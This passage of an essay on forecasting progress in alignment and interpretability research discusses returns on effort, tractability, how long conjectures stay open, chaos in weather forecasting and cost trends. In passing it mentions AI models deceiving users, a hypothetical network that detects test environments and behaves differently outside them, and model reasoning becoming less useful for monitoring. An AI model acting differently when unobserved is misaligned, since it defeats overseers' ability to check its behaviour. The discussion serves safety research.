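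The reader accepted a limited version of this argument, perhaps for individual researchers, but not as an explanation of the gap between whole fields. Physicists set out to explain how planets and thrown objects move, and they succeeded. They went on to explain heat and electricity, and later the inside of the atom. Herrmann and colleagues agreed that their hypotheses explain only a modest part of the gap, but added that a field's ratio of successes to failures is hard to judge because people forget the failures. Forgotten failures would mean that physicists succeed less often than their reputation suggests, but not that they had to give up their original questions, and they plainly didn't give up on the motion of the planets.

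Another reader noticed that people have a folk physics as well as a folk psychology. Anyone can picture the path of a thrown rock or guess where a dropped apple will land, so evolution has already given people some of the easy insights in physics too. The hypothesis therefore holds only if evolution gave people more of the easy insights in psychology than in physics, which is plausible for a social species but hard to measure.

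One commenter suggested a blunter explanation, that physical scientists are cleverer on average than social scientists, economists excepted. Another replied that any such difference could result from noisy data and vague concepts, which may put able people off. The first commenter agreed that causation could run both ways, but thought it just as likely that hard problems would attract the ablest people. Herrmann and colleagues answered that their hypotheses concern how hard a field appears, regardless of who works in it. They also proposed testing the prediction that fields explain less of the variation in their data when their researchers report being more tied to particular questions. The test would have to separate the effect of commitment from that of talent, because able people may avoid fields in which they can't choose what to work on.

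In *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences*, McAllister (2026) describes a different kind of freedom, the freedom to replace a field's basic categories. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a magnetic needle. Ampère explained this by a law of force and Faraday by fields, and physicists didn't fully fit it into their theory until the 1880s. They could change their basic categories so drastically because anyone could reproduce the effect and check that it was the same one. An anthropologist who studies rites of passage can't do this. Washing someone or cutting their hair is a rite only because of what it means to the people involved, so an anthropologist who discarded those meanings could no longer identify the rites the theory was meant to explain. McAllister thinks the human sciences can still progress,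 but not by replacing their basic categories wholesale.

### Free questions in interpretability, a fixed one in alignment

Interpretability researchers have much of the physicist's freedom to choose questions and concepts. If they can't explain how a model writes a poem, they can ask how it adds two numbers. They can also describe a network in units other than neurons and check the new description against the same outputs. The question for alignment research as a whole is fixed, because the field exists to find out how to make AI systems do what people intend. A theory without the idea of intention would no longer be about alignment, so researchers can't discard that idea, much as McAllister's anthropologist can't discard the meaning of a rite.

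In the model with evenly spread hardness, a question fixed in advance has an expected hardness of 0.5 and a 90% chance of being between 0.05 and 0.95. The easiest of 99 freely chosen questions has an expected hardness of 0.01 and a 95% chance of being below 0.03. So the best result from a field that can choose its questions will probably come sooner than the answer to a fixed question, and forecasters can predict its hardness more precisely. A forecaster could reasonably be confident that interpretability researchers will soon explain something impressive, but very unsure when they will be able to tell whether a model is deceiving its users.

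If the tasks are independent, the impressive result gives no information about the question of deception. In practice, a tool built for one question often helps with another, so the result gives some information. But researchers chose the successful question partly because it was easy, so a forecaster who treats it as typical will be too optimistic about the rest.

The contrast between the two fields is less sharp than this. Funders who pay for interpretability because they want to detect deception are making a rigid demand, and alignment researchers have plenty of smaller questions to choose from. For example, one open question listed by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is whether a network must learn certain abilities early in training or can learn them at any time, which researchers can answer without solving alignment.

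Whether the smaller questions help depends on how many of them must be solved to achieve alignment. If any one of several approaches would be enough, the field's prospects depend on the easiest, as in Proposition 1, and adding another approach improves them. If all of them are required, the field's prospects depend on the hardest, and adding another requirement makes them worse. For four independent questions with hardness spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected hardness is 0.2 for the easiest and 0.8 for the hardest.

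One commenter on the essay by Herrmann and colleagues thought that rigid demands could drive careful researchers out of a field as well as slow it down. In the commenter's view, people who claim to have answers do well when the public badly wants answers and researchers have no good way to find them. The commenter was thinking of nutrition and psychology but added that this "doesn't bode well for alignment". This is a conjecture, but if it's right, a field under this pressure would report many solutions, few of which would hold up when someone else tested them.

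### The chance that more effort solves a problem

People can estimate quite well how much effort some tasks will take. Someone who has proofread two pages, for example, can say roughly how long a whole book will take. Nobody can estimate even the order of magnitude of the effort needed for a commercially viable fusion reactor, a proof of the Goldbach conjecture or a precise description of human values. Cotton-Barratt (2014) worked out how to reason about such problems in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* and a related series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

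Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D. People solve it once they have spent D units of effort, and their effort yields nothing before then. They don't know D in advance. He considers cases where they would put no more than about a 30% chance on any tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 units. Someone that uncertain should have beliefs that form a broad, smooth curve when difficulty is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and a flat line is a fair approximation to the middle of that curve. In his illustration, the approximation is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two. This flat distribution, called log-uniform, makes a difficulty between 10 and 100 units as likely as one between 100 and 1,000.

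The line can't be flat for ever, or the probabilities would not add up to 1. If a is the least effort the problem could need and b is the greatest, the chance of solving it with a total effort of z is

ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

Now suppose that people have already spent y units without success. They have learned that D is greater than y, so they should discard the part of the distribution below y and scale up the rest. The chance that raising total effort from y to z solves the problem is then

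ln(z/y) / ln(b/y).

The lower limit a has dropped out, so a forecaster needs only the effort spent so far and a guess at the upper limit b. If the problem could need up to 1,000 times the effort so far, then the chance that doubling the effort solves it is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 0.693/6.908, which is about 10%.

| Greatest effort the problem could need | Chance of success if total effort doubles | Chance of success if total effort rises tenfold |
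|---|---|---|
| 10 times the effort so far | 30% | 100% |
| 100 times | 15% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 times | 5% | 17% |

The answer isn't very sensitive to b. If a forecaster sets b to 1,000 when the right figure is a million, the answer will be off by a factor of two.

Returns on effort are logarithmic because, before any work starts, each doubling within the range has the same chance of success. But each doubling takes as much effort as all the earlier work combined. If the first doubling in the example fails, the next one has a slightly better chance, at 11%, but takes twice as much effort, so the chance of success per unit of effort falls to a little over half of what it was.

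To convert effort into years, we have to forecast how fast effort will grow. Suppose that a team of constant size has worked on the problem for ten years and that b is again 1,000 times the effort so far. The team has an even chance of success by the time total effort has grown about 32-fold, which will take another 306 years. If total effort instead doubles every two years, an even chance on the same problem is about ten years away.

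Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is then α/z, where z is the effort so far and α describes how quickly the tail thins out. (This α is not the exponent in Gros's relation.) Each doubling of effort has the same chance of success however many earlier doublings have failed, and that chance is about 10% when α is 0.15. The two distributions lead to similar advice for the near future. He thinks people will find it easier to guess b than α, since b is an amount of effort they can picture.

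Both distributions assume that the problem is soluble. If there is only a 50% chance that it is, the 10% becomes 5%. The distributions are also wrong when people know something about the problem's structure. A project may include a routine part that requires at least 1,000 units, so it can't succeed with fewer. Or there may be a slow but certain method that requires 100,000 units, in which case much of the probability is at that figure. A smooth curve also gives a tiny chance that spending another $100 on fusion research today would produce a working reactor tonight, which nobody who follows the field believes.

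Dividing a problem into parts may not improve the forecast much. Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all of the difficulty may lie in a single sub-question, so answering the others helps very little. A team that has answered nine of its ten sub-questions may still have nearly all of the work left.

### From one problem to a whole field

Cotton-Barratt expects logarithmic returns for whole research fields too, as long as a field contains many separate problems whose difficulties differ widely. Suppose a field has ten problems that take 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., 512 units of effort to solve. Solving the easiest three takes 7 units, the easiest four 15 and the easiest five 31, so doubling the total effort solves about one more problem. Researchers don't need to know which problems are easy. If they put equal effort into every problem that is still open, doubling the effort per problem also solves one more.

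If effort grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress is linear in time. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred logarithmic returns from his observation that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt derived the same law from theory before he found Rescher's work. He adds the example of new drugs, which American regulators have approved at a roughly constant rate despite exponentially rising spending. Gros's figures for life expectancy show the same pattern. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) claim that knowledge in general grows this way.

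Such data fit the law but don't prove it. Drug approvals may have stayed flat for other reasons, such as stricter rules. A count of "first-rate" discoveries depends on who judges them, and if judges tend to honour about the same number each year, the total will grow linearly regardless of what laboratories produce.

The law should also fail early in a field's life, when returns are better than it predicts, and late, when they are worse. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. A young field that became a hundred times larger would therefore have ten times as many first-rate contributors. Alignment research is young, so the square root is the more natural guess for it, though counting good researchers measures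 progress only indirectly.

A field's total output is also easier to forecast than whether any one problem will be solved. Suppose that 100 unrelated problems each have a 10% chance of being solved in the next doubling of effort. There is about a 94% chance that between 5 and 15 of them will be solved. A planner who needs one particular problem solved still has only a 10% chance of success.

### How widely tractability can vary

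Funders often compare problems by multiplying their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability here means the share of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling its resources. Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that tractability hardly ever outweighs the other two factors, as it could if one problem were a million times as tractable as another.

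Kwa's baseline is a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa finds this too pessimistic for nearly any solvable problem. He thinks 1,000 times the resources would give people a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open question about prime numbers. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy rarely remain unsolved, which leaves a range of 1% to 100% per doubling.

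Cotton-Barratt's formula provides a check on the lower end of Kwa's range. For a doubling to have only a 1% chance, b would have to be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the effort so far, which is more than anyone could muster. So if a problem is definitely soluble with a conceivable amount of effort, and nothing else is known about its difficulty, the chance per doubling should be above 1%. Under those two conditions, Kwa's range is, if anything, too wide.

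The range depends mostly on its conditions. If a problem has only a one in a thousand chance of being soluble, the 10% falls to 0.01%, far outside the range. Kwa accepts this and excludes problems that may be impossible, as well as those that nobody knows how to begin. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, because nobody there had a way to attack them.

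The other condition fails when we already know something about the costs. One commenter noted that when COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine, but it was obvious that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not get one made and distributed to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given a good chance. Another commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation to fund. In a field that neglected, doubling a tiny budget may achieve nothing.

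A third objection used the example of a researcher who will solve alignment after 20 years of work. Today's work is the same whether we call the problem "solve alignment" or "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow", but it completes a far larger share of the second. Kwa replied that anyone who knows the work will take 20 years is no longer ignorant of its difficulty, so the logarithmic assumption doesn't apply. This is a fair defence of his argument, but the example also shows that tractability depends on where people draw the boundaries of a problem. That is a difficulty for alignment, because researchers disagree about what solving it would involve.

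The discussion also covered what past failure implies about the chance of future success. Suppose a school student has worked on a mathematics problem for 100 hours without solving it. One side thought the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, because the student might find a trick. The other thought the chance could reasonably be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones. Researchers in a field can learn new methods, which is a reason to think they are more likely to succeed than the stuck student.

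For alignment, the chance per doubling depends largely on whether Kwa's exclusions apply. One commenter quoted a summary according to which staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on alignment for longer than most, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. If they are right, the chance per doubling could be far below 1%. People who work on scalable oversight or interpretability presumably believe they have a place to start. Experts have rated the tractability of particular branches, but their ratings can't settle this disagreement if the experts are divided over it too.

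Even where Kwa's argument holds, it is more useful to funders than to forecasters. A funder comparing two causes can conclude that a thousandfold difference in importance probably matters more than any difference in tractability. But for forecasting, the argument only places the next doubling of effort's chance of success between 1% and 100%, a range that includes almost every opinion about alignment.

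### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematicians record when they pose open questions, so conjectures offer a rare chance to measure how long hard problems last. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports data on conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, collected by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group recorded when each conjecture was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. It then used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive. This method keeps unresolved conjectures in the sample, so one that has been open for 80 years counts as lasting at least 80 years.

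The share of conjectures still unresolved fell exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. This implies an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in any given decade (1 − 2^(−10/117) = 0.058), however old it is.

Several biases affect the figure, not all in the same direction. People are probably more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually proved it, which makes old conjectures look easier than they were. But conjectures also become famous by going unproved for a long time, and one that somebody settles within a month may never get a name, which makes the typical conjecture look harder than it is. Bergal adds that the far end of the curve is based on few cases.

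Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, analysed a similar list of 144 conjectures, of which 60 were resolved and 84 open. In their best simple model, an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being resolved each year, which means a half-life of 69 years and a chance of just under 10% per decade. They put little trust in this model, because three other distributions fitted about as well and their data appeared to be missing many conjectures that had lasted from a few years to a few decades. The number of conjectures had also grown by about 2% a year, so most were too recent to show whether they would stay open for a long time.

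The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) recounts that *New Scientist* used 18 solved conjectures to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle the question by 2024. Leaving out unsolved conjectures made quick solutions look more common than they are. Hisano and Sornette followed up this forecast and calculated 41%. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only about 11%. The year 2024 passed without an accepted proof, as the lower figure would lead us to expect, though one outcome can't show which method is better.

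Kwa cites the conjecture data in support of logarithmic returns. Roughly the same percentage of conjectures is solved each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, so each doubling of effort seems to add the same chance of a solution. This inference requires that the effort devoted to each conjecture has grown. But Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew about as fast as the world's population, which they used as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. If open conjectures and mathematicians grew at the same rate, each conjecture got about the same attention every year. Logarithmic returns would then make an old conjecture less likely to be solved in the next decade than a young one, and the exponential curve shows no such decline. The number of mathematicians has probably grown faster than the population, however, so the data don't settle whether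 returns are logarithmic.

A base rate like this still leaves a wide forecast for any single problem. With a half-life of 117 years, a newly posed conjecture has a 90% chance of being resolved between about 9 and 506 years from now. AI systems that solve open mathematical problems could also make a rate based on human mathematicians obsolete.

Bergal suggests using the data as a starting point for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that these resemble mathematical problems. The resemblance is closest in agent foundations, where researchers also try to prove theorems. But the 117 years begin only once someone has stated a conjecture precisely, so they don't include the time spent finding the right statement, which is much of the work in agent foundations.

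## Chaos and a changing subject

People who think a field is too chaotic to forecast may mean that its subject is chaotic, as the weather is, or that its research depends on unpredictable accidents. They may also mean that the subject changes while researchers study it, as AI does with every new model. A field can have one of these problems without the others.

### Errors that double

A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow until they determine the outcome. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything to the left of the decimal point, so that 0.8 becomes 1.6 and then 0.6. Suppose the true starting value is 0.300 but a forecaster measures it as 0.301.

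| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Forecast | 0.301 | 0.204 | 0.816 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |

The error doubles at every step, and by step 8 the forecast is useless.

If the forecaster can accept an error of 0.1, forecasts with a starting error of e stay useful for about log₂(0.1/e) steps. That is 6.6 steps for a starting error of 0.001, and 16.6 steps for an error a thousand times smaller. Every ten extra steps therefore require measurements about a thousand times more precise. But good enough measurements allow a forecast of any length, and a forecaster whose measurements become twice as precise every year can forecast one step further every year.

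### Forecasting a chaotic atmosphere

The atmosphere is probably harder to forecast than this. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the weather grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. If so, each improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by less than the last. For example, if halving the starting error added a week, and each further halving added half as much time as the one before, the total gain could never exceed two weeks.

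Two weeks is also the conventional limit for real forecasts. Beyond that, according to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), a detailed forecast is no better than the average weather for the season. The figure is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model, in which errors doubled every five days.

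Within this limit, forecasts have improved steadily. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, report that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead were gaining about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, had earlier found a similar gain of about one day over roughly the 1990s in the northern hemisphere, using three global forecasting systems.

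Progress may have sped up since then. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI forecasts' errors up to about two weeks ahead are typically 5–15% lower. For rain and snow, this gives half a day to a day of extra warning, equal to five to ten years of progress at the old pace. The comparison is rough, because the old pace was measured on air pressure patterns rather than rain. The physics-based system also had an unusually good year, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the improvement in forecast skill as the largest in over a decade. But ECMWF's advisers still saw no robust gain in forecasts of summer warmth and winter cold three to four weeks ahead.

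So a field can advance steadily even though its subject is chaotic. Bauer and colleagues attribute the progress in weather forecasting to better models of small-scale processes such as cloud formation, better estimates of the starting state, and the practice of running many forecasts at once. These advances came from many teams over decades. One method of fitting a model to observations took more than ten years to develop and put into use, and satellite data gradually made forecasts for the southern hemisphere as good as those for the northern. With so many separate contributions, progress probably didn't depend on a single bottleneck. Meteorologists can also compare every forecast with the actual weather within days, a regular check that interpretability researchers lack. Bauer and colleagues consider the ability to check forecasts this way a fundamental advantage over many other sciences.

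How far ahead meteorologists can forecast also depends on what they want to predict. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation. Forecasters can also estimate how far to trust a particular forecast by running the model many times from slightly different starting states. If the runs agree, the forecast is fairly safe. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) explains that even short forecasts need this, because on some days small errors grow fast enough to ruin a forecast well inside the usual limit. Forecasters can use the spread between the runs to warn users of this.

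Even the two-week limit is open to dispute. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They adjusted each starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and a subset of 61 forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather.

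The result also may not hold for the real atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models of several designs lack the rapid growth of very small errors that Lorenz described. If GraphCast lacks it too, an experiment inside GraphCast could easily overestimate how far ahead anyone could predict actual weather.

### Processes without a shortcut

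Measurement error is a smaller problem in the study of neural networks, because researchers can read a network's parameters exactly. But exact knowledge may not be enough to predict the outcome of a process if the process is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find its outcome except by running it.

Chaos and irreducibility are different. The doubling rule is chaotic, but it has a shortcut. Starting from exactly 0.3, the values run 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then repeat, so the value at step 1,000 is 0.8. But for some grids of cells that change colour by a fixed rule, nobody has found a way to get the thousandth pattern without working through the 999 before it, even though the starting pattern is known exactly.

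*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that advanced AI systems are probably irreducible in this sense. It draws an analogy with ecology. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead, but ecologists often can't predict the effects of an invasive species, because they can't list in advance every feature of the environment that will matter, the species interact in complicated ways, and living things create situations that never existed before. The author thinks the same is true of AI agents and the environments they act in. If so, running an agent in an environment is the most efficient way to find out what it will do there, and studying its internal workings provides no shortcut.

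The author accepts that some predictions may be possible if they leave out detail. Ecologists, for example, may be able to predict roughly which kinds of tree will make up a forest, though not which tree will fill a particular gap. But the author expects such predictions to be limited in scope, and prefers simple safety measures, such as restricting the actions an AI system can take.

One commenter replied that predictions of this kind could be what safety researchers need. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a network checks whether it is still in a test environment, and that changing the result of this check makes it behave very differently. The commenter called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but did not think the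 argument from irreducibility rules it out.

Much therefore depends on whether deception is more like winning a game or choosing a move. According to the essay, deceptive intent is probably a fine detail of a network's internal activity, and a sign of it found in testing may not be reliable in a new environment. Other readers objected that irreducibility is a matter of degree. Chemists predict many reactions well from simplified models, while ecologists' predictions are often poor. Neural networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to repeat, as in chemistry, so it is hard to say which science interpretability will resemble.

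The essay's main historical example is weak. It blames irreducibility for the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain in detail. But one prominent critic it quotes called the simulation "radically premature", which is a complaint about timing. Other readers thought poor management and hype could explain the failure just as well.

Weather models offer better evidence on whether leaving out detail helps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz's simplified atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small disturbances. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The network trained on all of it reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained only on the slow variables at widely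 spaced times. Their explanation is that the second network learned the average effect of the small disturbances without also learning how fast errors in them grow.

This supports the commenter's reply, at least for weather. Leaving out detail can improve a forecast of the large patterns, even when the details drive the real system. But AI weather models do poorly on extremes more severe than any in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the missing detail may be part of the reason. Safety researchers worry most about the equivalent cases, in which an AI system is used in a situation unlike those in its tests.

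Even if the essay is right, irreducibility limits what interpretability researchers can eventually achieve but doesn't determine how quickly they will achieve it. Its author expects slow progress, but infers this largely from the slow progress of neuroscience.

### Whether accidents steer research

Research could be chaotic even if its subject is simple. If a chance observation determines which idea a field pursues, tiny differences in one year could lead to a very different field twenty years later.

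Popper had a more general argument against predicting research. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The second premise rests on logic, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. He also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

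The argument is strong against predicting the content of a discovery, but much weaker against predicting that people will answer a given question. In the 1990s, biologists could forecast that they would finish sequencing the human genome before they knew the sequence. Similarly, a forecaster can give a probability that interpretability researchers will have a reliable lie detector by 2030 without knowing how it would work. But the forecaster can't list all the concepts such a detector might need, so they can't easily judge how much work is left.

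Simultaneous discovery is evidence that accidents matter less than they seem to. Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. Nobody can rerun history to see whether small changes would have altered it, but independent discoveries come close to a natural experiment. If discovery were chaotic, small differences between researchers should lead them to different ideas. Darwin and Wallace had quite different lives but reached much the same theory, presumably because they had read some of the same books and faced the same puzzles. Losing either of them would probably have delayed the theory rather than prevented it.

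This doesn't mean that anyone could have foreseen these discoveries. Suppose 1,000 findings are within reach and each of 1,000 researchers picks one at random and finds it. On average, about 368 findings will have no discoverer, 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more. So about 42% of the findings made will have more than one discoverer, although nobody could have predicted which ones. Lists of famous coincidences are also selective, because historians notice a race between two people more readily than an idea that only one person had.

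Data on scientists' careers point to a similar mixture of order and chance. Clauset (2021) reviews this work in *Prediction and it limits for scientific discovery*, a talk based partly on a 2017 essay he wrote with Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra. The essay arranges 17 major discoveries by how much they surprised people. Penicillin and the radiation left over from the Big Bang are near the unexpected end, while the structure of DNA and the detection of gravitational waves are near the expected end. Any single answer to whether science is predictable would therefore be wrong for many of the 17.

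Clauset considers most citation counts highly predictable, along with broad trends such as the cost of batteries. The timing of a scientist's biggest discovery and the long-term impact of a proposed project appear fundamentally unpredictable to him. In a study of papers in the *Physical Review* journals, a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications. For the physicist Kenneth Wilson, who won a Nobel Prize in 1982, it was the 17th of 48. Someone who knew that Wilson would write 48 papers, and had only a paper's position to go on, could have done no better than to give each a 1 in 48 chance of being the most cited.

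Averages can also hide how much individuals vary. In a study of computer science professors, the average number of papers per year rose to a peak about five years after hiring and then declined. Only about 20% of the careers the study examined in detail followed this pattern. A funder could use the average to predict a large department's output, but it would be a poor predictor of any one professor's output.

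Clauset also warns that the data are crude and don't directly measure knowledge or progress, so better data might remove some of the unpredictability. But more data may not solve another problem he raises, which is that statistical methods rely on past discoveries, while a new discovery is valuable largely because it differs from them. This argument is close to Popper's, though it rests on how forecasting methods work rather than on logic.

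### Findings that lapse when models change

The atmosphere obeyed the same physics in 2015 as in 1981, so meteorologists could keep building on what they had learned. AI researchers, by contrast, study models that companies replace every few months, and a finding about an old model may not hold for the new one.

Some models, for example, write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have another AI system read it, to look for signs of bad behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra had become less useful for monitoring. We can't tell from one report how often this will happen, but it does show that a safety method can become less useful even as researchers get better at using it.

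Weather forecasters have had a similar experience. They learned from physics-based models that finer detail generally makes forecasts more accurate, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the opposite when they compared four versions of an AI model called Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. The detail in the training data may not explain the whole difference, because the one-hour version also has to reuse its own output 24 times as often, which gives its mistakes more chances to build up.

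Other findings do carry over. The butterfly effect is missing from AI weather models with very different designs, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the coarse data that all of them learned from. If they are right, the finding should hold for any new model trained on similar data, whatever its design, and should start to fail as the data become more complete. Researchers can therefore extend a finding to future models more easily when they understand its cause.

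A single successful transfer isn't enough to show that a finding is general. In an earlier study of one heatwave, Vonich and Hakim found that starting states adjusted for GraphCast improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecasts about as much as GraphCast's own. They took this as a sign that the adjustments mostly corrected errors in the starting data. In the larger study, the improvement in Pangu-Weather peaked at 21%, four days ahead. They concluded that the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults, and that part of the benefit was lost on a different model.

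In interpretability, methods may outlast particular findings. The car detector that Olah and his colleagues studied belongs to one image classifier, but other researchers can search for the inputs that most activate a neuron in any network they have access to. They have to repeat the search for each new model, so whether the field accumulates knowledge will depend partly on how easy that becomes.

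An invented example shows how much the survival of findings matters. Suppose researchers make 10 useful findings during each generation of models, and each finding has a 50% chance of still holding for the next generation. If r is the number of new findings per generation and p is the chance of survival, the number of valid findings at the end of a generation levels off at

r / (1 − p),

which is 20 in this case. After that, researchers work as hard as ever, but each year's new findings only replace the ones that lapse. If 90% of findings survive instead, the total levels off at 100, although it takes about seven generations to get halfway there. Faster releases also make things worse. If companies bring out new models twice as often and the researchers don't speed up, they make only 5 findings per generation. With a 50% chance of survival, the total then levels off at 10.

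## Extrapolating measured trends

If a measured quantity has improved steadily for long enough, a forecaster can ignore much of what makes the field complex or chaotic. The simplest forecast is that the quantity will keep improving at its past rate. Economists and physicists have tested such forecasts on the costs of manufactured products, for which there are long records.

### A random walk with drift

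Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester fibre and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Gordon Moore had predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond assumed more generally that each technology improves by a roughly constant percentage a year, without needing to know why some improve faster than others. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, their model is

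y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a shortage makes a product more expensive one year, later declines start from that higher cost.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes and assumed that this average change would repeat τ times. Such a forecast can be wrong because the next τ years bring new shocks, which add τK² to the expected squared error. It can also be wrong because an average of m noisy changes misses the true drift, with a variance of K²/m. Repeating that mistake for τ years multiplies its variance by τ². The expected squared error is therefore

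K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two sources of error are equal when τ = m, that is, when people forecast as far ahead as their data reach back. Beyond that point, error in the estimated drift adds more to the forecast error than new shocks do.

Forecasters must also estimate K from the same m changes. In units of that estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.07 with 33 yearly changes, 2 with five, and infinite with three.

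Solar panels are one of their examples. A panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The logarithm of the price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, or about 10%, with a K of 0.15 and 33 years of changes to learn from. Five years ahead, the standard error is 0.15 × √(5 + 25/33), or 0.36. Seventeen years ahead, it is 0.15 × √(17 + 289/33), or 0.76. In dollars per watt, with ranges of two standard errors on either side, the forecasts are:

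| Year | Middle forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.24 to $1.02 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.03 to $0.69 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The last column includes a correction that Farmer and Lafond found they needed when they tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted.

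Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between shocks, since a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. In their corrected model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next. The expected errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon when θ was 0.63, but the model failed their tests badly when θ was 0.

This agreement is partly expected, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors. Estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25, too low to pass the same tests. Still, one adjustable number could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons, so the match is some evidence for the model. Farmer and Lafond could not say whether the model is correctly specified.

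Real forecasters would probably do somewhat worse. The test excluded thirteen technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. The remaining technologies are not a random sample either, since many are chemicals and most of the data come from published cost curves. Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slower than forecast, though there were few data that far ahead. But expert forecasts can be worse. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

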